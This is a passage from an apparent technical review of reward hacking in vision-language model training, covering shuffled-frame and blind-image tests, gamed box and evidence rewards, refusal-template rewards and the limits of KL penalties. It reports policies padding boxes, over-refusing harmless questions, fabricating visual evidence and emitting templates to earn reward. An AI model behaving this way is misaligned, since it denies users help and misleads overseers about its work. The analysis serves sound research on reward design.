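At intervals during training, Xu asked the model 640 five-option questions about the order of events, first with the original video and then with its frames shuffled, and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. A model that follows the order of events should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled. Without any penalty, the share of unchanged answers was 75–78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% by about step 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve.

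Xu interprets the jump as the point where the model stops using the video. But even before the jump, shuffling the frames did not affect about three quarters of the answers. The shuffled video also contains all the original frames, so a model could ignore only their order and still recognize the people and objects in them.

To control this behavior, Xu subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

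Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. The table shows the later levels in each run and the reward when all three are 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Reward for such an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 0 |
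| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | −1 |

A stronger penalty made more answers depend on the order of the frames. In a single run with $\lambda = 1$, the share of answers that stayed the same when the frame order changed first rose to about 89%, then fell to 67%.

The penalty was more effective when it started early. Xu took the model from the unpenalized run at three points and trained it for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$. The share fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, reached 74–78% when it started during the jump, and remained at 78–88% when it started afterwards. However, 50 steps may have been too few to undo an established behavior, since the run with the same penalty from the beginning lasted 150 steps.

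Xu attributes the lower accuracy to the model losing correct answers it had reached through shortcuts. A less favorable explanation is that the reward may have encouraged wrong answers. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer in the right format receives a reward of 0.1, more than an answer that is correct with or without shuffling the frames. This gives the policy a small incentive to answer wrongly when one frame is enough to answer the question, and the incentive is much larger with $\lambda = 2$.

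Some of the change looks useful. The share of answers that were correct and changed after shuffling (the third column minus the fourth) rose from 4% without a penalty to 14% and 17% with one, while total accuracy fell by 21 and 27 points. Even this gain is uncertain, because the penalty and the test used the same kind of shuffling, so the policy may have learned to answer differently whenever the frames look out of order. The study covers one model, and only the run without a penalty had a second seed.

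### What a blind-image test can prove

A blind-image test removes the image or replaces it with a blank one. Researchers can do this during training, as in the mDPO experiment, to learn whether the images improved the result, or after training to learn how many questions the model can answer without the image. Neither result alone shows that preference training taught the model a shortcut.

A high score without the image doesn't prove that preference training taught the model to rely on language, mainly because some questions are easy to guess. A model that answers "brown" when asked about a bear it can't see will often be right, and it would have been right before preference training too. Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. A low score without the image doesn't prove that the model used the image well, because an unusual input can disrupt its answers. In the MBPO example,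 random noise led the models to give a general description instead of answering. The model's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either, since it may describe visual details that the model made up.

Testing the reference model the same way removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose it answers 70% of questions correctly with the image and 40% without, while the trained policy scores 74% and 60%. The benefit of the image has shrunk from 30 points to 14. The policy may now rely more on text, or it may have learned to guess better while still using the image whenever its guess and the image conflict.

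Evaluators can distinguish these cases with questions where the picture contradicts the likely guess, such as those about the polar bear and the green bananas. If the reference model answers 60% of these questions correctly and the policy only 45%, and most errors match what each model guesses without the image, then preference training has made the answers depend more on the language prior. If both score 60%, the policy's better guesses have not lowered its accuracy on these questions.

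## Rewards that check visual evidence, and how they are gamed

Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for correct final answers also reinforces lucky guesses that ignore the image. Developers can instead make part of the reward depend on what the image shows. These grounding-aware rewards can help, but policies have learned to pass several of the checks without making better use of the image.

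*Perception-R1* (2025) shows why such checks might be needed. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers, then examined 50 of the model's wrong answers on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark with images. The model had misread the image in 78% of them. On a random sample of 50 problems, its perception was not significantly better than before training.

### Four kinds of check

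In the check that needs the least computation, a program counts how many words from a reference answer, or from a list of visible objects, appear in the policy's answer. For the kitchen photograph, an answer that mentions the bananas, the mug and the clock would score well even if it got the time wrong. When the task involves locating objects, a program can measure how well the policy's bounding boxes overlap with the correct ones. A second vision-language model can also judge whether the image supports the answer.

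The remaining option is to gate training with simple questions about the image, such as which number the clock's short hand is near. The policy answers these first and learns from the main question only if it passes. LLaVA-RLHF's captions, the object-coverage rewards and mDPO's image comparison make training depend on the image in other ways.

### Too many boxes

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find objects named in the prompt, some of which weren't in the image. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for how correct and complete a set of labeled boxes is. But the official COCO software ignores object types that are absent from the image when it computes mAP. If the prompt names cups and dogs and the image has no dog, a box labeled "dog" doesn't lower the reward. The policy learned to output boxes for every object named in the prompt,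 often several times over.

The researchers then tested it on COCO photographs with all 80 object types in the prompt, which exposed the false boxes. The policy's mAP was 11.8, below the untrained model's 14.2. Precision had fallen from 56.1% to 46.0%, and recall had hardly changed. Their fix multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

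Here $L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of labeled boxes and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number the policy outputs. A policy that outputs twelve boxes for three objects keeps a quarter of its reward. With this factor, mAP rose to 21.1 and recall rose from 33.8% to 43.8%. The policy also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes.

The factor leaves a small gap because it compares only the counts. A policy that misses one of three objects can still add an invented dog without a penalty from it. Shen and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that the factor may make the policy too reluctant to output boxes.

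Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, found a more extreme case. Their method, TreeVGR, has the policy write down boxes for the relevant objects while it reasons. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A recall term averages the best overlap for each correct box, so extra boxes can raise recall but never lower it. A precision term averages the best overlap for each box the policy wrote. If the mug is the only relevant object, and the policy draws one box around it with an overlap of 0.9 and nine boxes that miss it, recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.09.

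They tested each term on TreeBench, which has 405 questions about small objects in crowded scenes. All the policies in the table started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Reward | Average box overlap (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 23.4 | 39.0 |
| Correct answer and format | 27.2 | 38.0 |
| The same, with box recall | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, with box precision | 20.6 | 45.4 |
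| The same, with both | 44.0 | 50.4 |

When the overlap reward measured only recall, the policy kept listing boxes and never answered the question. This is odd because it gave up as many as 2 points for a correct answer and the right format in exchange for an overlap reward of at most 1. Perhaps each extra box raised the reward slightly until the answer no longer fitted within the length limit. When the overlap reward measured only precision, the policy often boxed only some of the relevant objects, much as captioning models name fewer objects when the reward counts only errors.

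Newer methods include such safeguards from the start. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) uses stricter matching between predicted and correct boxes. *PointRL* (2026) rewards points instead of boxes, checks the number of points, and discourages duplicates. But a correct box doesn't prove that the policy used it. On TreeBench, box accuracy correlated less closely with correct answers on reasoning questions than on perception questions.

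### A controlled comparison of rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) compares several rewards on the same task. The rewards are automated, not learned from human preferences, but the researchers expect reward hacking with any imperfect reward learned from people too. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions about images. The models should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from 2,439 example answers, then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, about a third of them risky. The main test had 239 harmless and 81 risky questions.

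The outcome-only reward depends on whether the policy refuses:

| Question | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Borderline | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A program detects refusals from phrases such as "I cannot", without checking the rest of the answer, and subtracts 0.01 points per word. If the policy can't tell whether a question is risky or harmless, refusing has the higher expected score once the probability of risk exceeds one third. The length penalty lowers that threshold to 23% when the choice is between an eight-word refusal and a 100-word answer. The researchers deliberately made the scores lopsided to create an incentive for over-refusal.

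The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds points for words that match a reference answer:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of reference words in the policy's answer}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}}$$

An answer with a quarter of the reference's words gets 1.5 points, and one with all of them gets 3. Scoring by shared words blocks needless refusals but is a crude test of correctness. If the reference is "The mug on the table is white", the answer "The mug on the table is not white" gets all 3 points.

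The evidence-aware reward adds a check against a list of things visible in the image. A larger model wrote each list in advance, with 19 items on average. The policy gains up to 0.75 points for mentioning listed items and loses up to 1.6 points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference. A policy can earn the bonus by naming a knife and a table without using either to answer the question. The penalty also applies to correct paraphrases, such as "cup" where the list and the reference both have "mug".

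For chart questions, the researchers replaced the word check with a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which rates whether the answer is grounded in the image. A grounded answer gains 1 point, a partly grounded answer gains 0.25, and an ungrounded answer loses 1. The judge does not rate refusals.

### Counting hacks

The main metric is the reward hacking rate (RHR), the share of the trained policy's answers that an evaluator classifies as hacks. The evaluator is also Qwen3-VL-235B. Its instructions describe hacks as answers that ignore the question, refuse needlessly, default to a short template, are too cautious to help, or are written to look safe instead of to do the task.

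The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) covers only the questions on which the policy's answer got a higher reward than the fine-tuned model's:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hack} \,\big|\, r(y_{\text{policy}}) > r(y_{\text{fine-tuned}})\big)$$

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and 40 of the answers are hacks. If the reward rose on 50 of the questions, and 30 of the answers to those are hacks, RHR is 40% and NRFR is 60%. Hacks are therefore more common where the reward rose than they are overall. NRFR exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning "actively creates new failures".

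The metric doesn't quite establish that training made the answers worse, because it doesn't require the fine-tuned model's answer to have been sound. If the fine-tuned model already refused needlessly and the policy does so in fewer words, the new refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure. The evaluator also scored both models' answers from 0 to 10, which gives more direct evidence. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B policy averaged 0.98 points lower than the fine-tuned model, so training did make its answers worse.

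### Results from 2B to 32B

The table gives the reward hacking rate on the main safety test, in percent.

| Model size | Outcome only | With reference answers | With references and keyword-checked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and reference answers helped at every size. With references, the average rating rose slightly above the fine-tuned model's, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Even so, 40.0% of individual answers got worse with the 2B model and 26.4% with the 32B model.

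With the outcome-only reward, the 32B policy gave a worse answer than the fine-tuned model 54.9% of the time, three times its hacking rate, so many answers got worse without counting as hacks. The per-word penalty may partly explain this, since the reward does not credit useful content.

Adding borderline questions to both training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate further, from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with keyword-checked evidence. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose because refusing a borderline question always scores higher than answering it.

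### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three kinds of hack, and one answer can combine them. In over-refusal, the policy declines a harmless request. For example, it might say it can't help when asked the time in the kitchen photograph. Over-refusal is an extreme form of the cautious answer that commits to little, and it can score well when the reward penalizes unsafe answers much more than unhelpful ones.

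The policy fabricates evidence when it supports its answer with details that are irrelevant or aren't in the image. For example, it might correctly read an analog clock as ten to three but add that the digital display reads 2:50. Checking only the final answer would not reveal the problem, and the explanation would mislead anyone who relies on it to decide whether to trust the answer.

Template answers follow whatever form the reward favors, regardless of the question. In one test, researchers rewarded only the format of answers to chart questions. The reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value. The answer "I cannot assist. The image contains knives" combines a template with a visual detail, and a word check would give it credit for mentioning the knives.

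### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

To compare algorithms, the researchers used a reward that no developer would choose. It gave 5 points to the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whether the question was risky or harmless. Other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and all remaining answers lost 1 point. Long answers lost more. The researchers trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

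With GRPO, 48–53% of answers were hacks, depending on model size. With RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, the rate was 67–68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell as the models got larger, from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. RLOO did the most damage on harmless questions, where its 8B policy gave worse answers than the fine-tuned model 86.1% of the time.

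The researchers attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division of rewards by the spread within the group. Suppose one of eight answers contains the template and earns 5 points, while the other seven lose 1. RLOO gives the template an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it about 2.6. GRPO also learned most slowly in their 2B runs, so its lower rate may only reflect less progress toward the reward. A policy that fully maximized this reward would give the template every time, whichever algorithm trained it. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward instead of after equal training would help settle this.

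They recommend GRPO when developers are unsure of the reward. This is a reasonable precaution, but the test provides little evidence about which algorithm learns most from a good reward.

### Does the reliability of the verifier decide the outcome?

Adding visual evidence raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7% on safety questions, where a program matched keywords, but lowered it from 10.0% to 8.5% on chart questions, where a model judged the evidence. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the verifier is, and says that only the verifier changes in this comparison.

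Nobody tested the judge on the safety questions or the keywords on the charts, so the opposite results may be due to the different tasks. Unlike the judge, the keyword check also has a separate penalty for unlisted words, which could have caused the harm by itself.

On the chart task, the same model serves as the training judge and the evaluator, so the lower hacking rate may partly reflect answers tailored to that judge. The appendix says the evaluators never take part in training, but on this task the model behind them does. The evaluation instructions printed in the paper were written for safety questions and don't mention invented visual details, which the chart judge is meant to prevent. The paper doesn't describe the chart questions or say how many there were.

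The differences are also small. On 320 questions, 2.2 percentage points is about seven answers, which could easily be chance. But the keyword check raised the rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, so it probably didn't help and may have done slight harm. No similar repetition supports the chart result.

*Perception-R1* tests the same idea more cleanly. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to 1,442 geometry problems to compile lists of visual facts, such as the length of a line. A text-only model then checks which of these facts appear in the policy's answer, and the share found becomes part of the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same task with checkers of different sizes, and weaker checkers produced worse policies. With a 7-billion-parameter checker, accuracy on MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark, was 46.1%, compared with 47.4% before this training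 and 54.3% with the full method. With weak checkers, the visual reward also rose quickly and leveled off early, which suggests that the policy had found an easy way to earn it.

When the researchers replaced the list check with a reward model that could see the image, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, results were lower on all eight benchmarks. Accuracy on WeMath was 66.3%, compared with 72.0% for the full method and 69.5% for GRPO with no visual reward. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking. The list-based reward also had a problem. Rewarding the policy for stating visual facts made it repeat itself, so the full method penalizes repetition.

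Different judges can also push the same policy in opposite directions. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions, using two vision-language judges. With UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on many short captions, the policy's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself as the judge, which gave higher scores to long captions, the policy learned to write long passages only weakly connected to the image.

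Their alternative tests whether a caption is useful. A text-only model reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and its accuracy becomes the reward. To exclude questions that a model could guess, they kept only those that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. To evaluate the captions, they had a text-only model use them to answer questions from eleven benchmarks. The average score was 39.9 for the untrained policy, 38.4 after training with UnifiedReward, 42.5 with the policy's own base model as judge, and 48.3 with the question-based reward.

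This evaluation favors the question-based reward because the two use almost the same procedure. But in a separate test of caption quality, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factual accuracy from 79.3 to 80.5. Padding can still raise this reward, since a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to some question. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for captions longer than 2,048 tokens.

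These two studies support the claim that a poor verifier can make training useless or harmful, but not a general preference for model judges over simpler checks. A check against facts prepared in advance did better than a judge that could see the image, and two judges failed in opposite ways on the same task.

### PEARL's perception gate

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, present PEARL, which tests perception separately from reasoning. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the image with short, checkable answers. The policy answers the checklist five times, and the average share of correct answers is the perception score $\bar R_p$. If the score is zero, the policy skips the problem. Otherwise, it attempts the problem, and its update depends on the score:

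$$\hat A \leftarrow \hat A \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\, 0.5)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the usual GRPO advantage of an answer. The policy also earns a direct reward for correct checklist answers.

The gate is easy to pass. With four questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, although the update is then only a twentieth of its normal size. Improvement above a score of 0.5 makes no difference, so a policy that gets half the checklist right learns as much from the problem as one that gets all of it right.

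The results come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and are averages over six benchmarks for mathematics and logic with images.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8 |
| With a new filter for training problems and no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| With the gate and weighting (full PEARL) | 47.9 |

Each row adds to the one above. The gate and weighting account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points that PEARL gained over GRPO. They raised accuracy most on MathVerse, from 47.8% to 50.8%, but lowered it on LogicVista, from 54.0% to 51.9%.

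The gate seems to do little without the checklist reward. When Zhang and colleagues set that reward's weight to zero, the average was 44.8%, close to that of ordinary GRPO. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra practice in answering simple questions about images. A longer checklist based on detailed image descriptions scored 45.5%, against 47.9% for one based on the problem itself, so more visual questions aren't always better.

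PEARL also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Ordinary GRPO lowered its average from 62.0% to 61.1%, and PEARL raised it to 63.5%. On WeMath, GRPO reduced reasoning errors but hardly changed the number of perception errors, while PEARL reduced both.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* recommends gates like PEARL's as a safer alternative to rewards for visual evidence. But PEARL's gate selects problems rather than individual answers. All the answers to a problem share one perception score, which comes from separate attempts at the checklist. If the policy reads the clock in one answer and guesses the same time in another, both answers get the same advantage. A policy could therefore pass the checklist and still ignore the image when it reasons. To prevent this, the check would have to examine the evidence behind each answer, which the policy could again fabricate.

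## Loss of general ability and the limits of the KL penalty

A policy can also get worse at tasks that its reward never measured, such as reading a clock. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent such losses and reward hacking in general, but it penalizes improvements and errors equally.

### Exploited rewards and forgetting

A lower benchmark score can mean that the policy has exploited a flawed reward, or that training on a narrow set of questions has damaged abilities those questions didn't exercise. The second problem, called catastrophic forgetting, doesn't require a flawed reward. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The reward was mostly the same accuracy score they used for testing, so it left little to exploit.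 The model's average over eleven general scores still fell from 59.5 to 53.1. Its object-counting score fell from 82.9 to 70.1, while its MathVista score rose from 56.9 to 65.1. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, lowered the average to 44.9.

Developers can find the cause of a drop in general ability by changing one thing at a time. The reward was responsible if ability recovers when they switch to a more accurate reward but keep the same training questions. If it recovers when they instead keep the reward and add a wider range of questions, the model had been forgetting. In LLaVA-RLHF, the 7B model regained most of the score it had lost on MMBench after a redesign of the reward, so the reward was probably at least part of the problem.

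Testing related abilities alongside the trained task also helps distinguish reward hacking from side effects on other tasks. A growing gap between reward and quality on the trained task points to hacking. In experiments by Long and colleagues, GRPO made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions cover fewer objects, but the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions hardly changed, at 83.8% compared with 83.9%, so it had changed what it mentioned without becoming worse at recognizing objects. DPO slightly improved the captions but lowered yes/no accuracy to 71.8%, which looks more like a side effect on a different task.

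Even that drop doesn't prove that the model lost an ability. Lee's tests on POPE showed that a model can score lower only because it has become less likely to answer yes. A change in answer format can also lower a score, since a benchmark that requires one-word answers may mark a correct sentence as wrong.

### Easy pairs and DA-DPO

Training on preference pairs about hallucination can greatly lower a model's scores on general benchmarks. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLaVA models before and after DPO on BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers come from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. The general benchmarks included GQA, which asks open-ended questions about objects and their relations, and SEED-Bench, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

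| Model and training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench | AMBER captions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 63.8 | 36.4 |
| with DPO | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 | 70.5 | 35.7 |
| with DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 | 75.4 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1496.7 | 71.2 | 33.9 |
| with DPO | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1450.6 | 74.1 | 45.7 |
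| with DA-DPO | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1474.2 | 74.5 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 | 80.0 | 70.4 |
| with DPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| with DA-DPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551.4 | 73.7 | 51.8 |

Plain DPO lowered the smallest LLaVA-1.5 model's scores by almost 17 points on GQA and 8 on SEED-Bench. DA-DPO, the proposed alternative, recovered most of both losses but not the loss in MME perception.

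Qiu and colleagues blame easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously worse. They held out a tenth of the pairs, sorted these into four groups by difficulty, and tracked the implicit rewards during training. DPO raised the reward much more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, and this gap was smaller with DA-DPO. They call the larger increase on easy pairs overfitting. But the policy never trained on the held-out pairs, so their rising reward shows mainly that DPO keeps reinforcing distinctions that are already easy.

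To estimate difficulty, DA-DPO uses two existing models. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B supplies the log-probability of each answer. For both models, the method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, then converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the dataset. A high number means an easy pair. With $\hat c$ from CLIP and $\hat m$ from LLaVA, the pair's multiplier is

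$$\hat\beta = 0.53\,\hat c + 0.47\,\hat m + 1$$

CLIP gets slightly more weight because it picks the chosen answer more often on this dataset. The multiplier scales the usual $\beta$ in the DPO loss. With $\beta = 0.2$, an easy pair that both models score at 0.9 has an effective $\beta$ of 0.38, and a hard pair that both score at 0.1 has an effective $\beta$ of 0.22.

A larger $\beta$ gives easy pairs more influence at the start and reduces it only later. Let $g$ be the difference between the log-probability ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, of a pair's two answers. A pair with effective strength $b$ pushes the policy in proportion to $b\,\sigma(-bg)$. At the start, $g$ is zero, so the push is 0.19 for the easy pair and 0.11 for the hard one. When $g$ reaches 10, the easy pair's push has fallen to 0.008, below the hard pair's 0.022.

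### How much the weighting explains

The strength of the KL penalty also differs in the main comparison, because DPO used $\beta = 0.1$ and DA-DPO used $\beta = 0.2$ before its multiplier. Qiu and colleagues report a sweep that helps separate the two changes for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| β | DPO, GQA | DPO, SEED-Bench | DA-DPO, GQA | DA-DPO, SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
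| 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 in ordinary DPO restores almost all of the GQA score without any weighting by difficulty. The GQA score rises by 13 points, but the SEED-Bench score falls by 10, so the weighting seems to help on SEED-Bench. These opposite changes are hard to explain as a gradual loss of ability. A change in how the model formats its answers might be part of the reason.

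Removing the easiest pairs had mixed results, which suggests that they are not the whole problem. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% improved GQA to between 53.3 and 56.3, but SEED-Bench fell to between 50.3 and 52.2, below ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest that filtering also discards useful variety. The hardest pairs also aren't necessarily the best ones, because some of their "rejected" answers are correct.

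The choice of preference data also made a large difference. With 10,000 of the human votes collected for LLaVA-RLHF, ordinary DPO lowered GQA only from 62.0 to 60.7 and SEED-Bench from 66.1 to 64.5. With 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, GQA fell to 59.8 and SEED-Bench to 63.5. Both sets are much smaller than BPO, so the milder losses could reflect less training as well as better pairs. DA-DPO added at most 1.5 points on either benchmark.

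DA-DPO also doesn't reliably protect newer models. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with it on 50,000 BPO pairs left the SEED-Bench score at about 76 but lowered GQA from 62.5 to 56.4, POPE from 88.6 to 80.6, and AMBER coverage from 68.0% to 57.6%.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula for the best policy, from which the DPO loss follows, also explains why a larger $\beta$ can limit damage without removing its cause. To derive it, take a single image and question, for which the policy maximizes

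$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, since its values don't sum to one. Dividing it by $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ turns it into one:

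$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and its KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a grounded answer with probability 0.90 and a padded one with probability 0.10. The reward model mistakenly scores the padded answer at 1.5 and the grounded one at 1.0. The odds of the padded answer start at 1 to 9, and the best policy multiplies them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

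| β | Probability of the padded answer | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.96 |

Even a very strong KL penalty only lowers the padded answer's probability toward its original 0.10. As long as the reward model ranks that answer first, the optimal policy gives it more often than the reference model did.

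### What the penalty cannot do

The formula does not account for whether the reward is accurate. Even if the rewards were accurate and the rarer answer were better, the policy with $\beta = 1$ would give it only 15% of the time. A penalty strong enough to suppress padding therefore also suppresses improvements with the same reward advantage and starting probability.

Some harmful changes also cause very little divergence. Suppose the reference model ends half of its captions after the third sentence. A policy that always stops there, and otherwise writes the same text, has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many objects it leaves out. A policy that learns to get 20 object words right, when the reference model already gets each one right 85% of the time, has a divergence of $20\log(1/0.85)$, or 3.25. The accurate policy therefore needs almost five times as much extra reward to offset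 its penalty. This may be one reason captions can become less complete even with a KL penalty, as they did in the CHAIR-DPO experiments.

The KL penalty also does little to stop a model from exploiting rare but extreme reward errors. For example, an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times might wrongly receive 1,000 points from the reward model. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08. Average quality barely falls at that stage because most answers stay the same.

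The same $\beta$ also has different effects in different algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, multiplying every reward by ten hardly changes its updates. The formula for the best policy therefore no longer gives the exact trade-off between reward and divergence, and developers can't simply copy a good $\beta$ from PPO to GRPO.

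### Tests of KL strength in vision-language models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the KL penalty in vision-language models, and most measure ordinary accuracy with automatically checked answers. They provide little evidence of how well the penalty prevents a policy from exploiting a reward learned from human votes.

Studies disagree on how much the KL coefficient $\beta$ matters. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) varied it for a visual reasoning method built on GRPO, using 5,000 training examples. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.2%, even without the penalty. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained a model to locate elements on a computer screen, found GRPO sensitive to the coefficient. It got its best results by multiplying $\beta$ by each answer's reward divided by the maximum reward, which gives high-scoring answers a stronger penalty.

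Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks in turn, once with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) and once without. Final accuracy on these tasks was similar, at 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without, but the run without it became unstable and needed several restarts. The effect on POPE depended on the prompt. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, it scored 88.5 with the penalty and 74.2 without. When it answered directly, it scored 84.0 with the penalty and 87.6 without. Training without the penalty therefore made the written reasoning much less reliable, but it didn't destroy the model's ability to recognize objects.

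With the penalty, GRPO raised the same model's score on MMMU from 52.1 to 54.2, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 40.1. Lai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They suggest this is because GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, while supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model toward the given answer. Luo and colleagues reply that the training tasks were two to seven years older than the model, which may already have been trained on similar data. Their five tasks date from 2025 and led to the larger losses described above.

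### A penalty measured on the wrong questions

Luo and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy on each task, measured right after training on that task and again after training on all five.

| Model and training | Right after each task | After all tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
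| 4B, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. The final accuracy results support this, since accuracy was higher with the penalty for the 4B model but lower for the 2B model. But both models lost less accuracy with the penalty. For the 2B model, this was partly because it had learned less to begin with.

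The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the current training questions, but forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved on other questions. If rewards on an old task range from 0 to 1, average performance on it can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence for whole answers to that task's questions. For example, a divergence of 0.02 on questions about clocks limits the change on those questions to 10 percentage points, but the same divergence on chart questions does not limit it.

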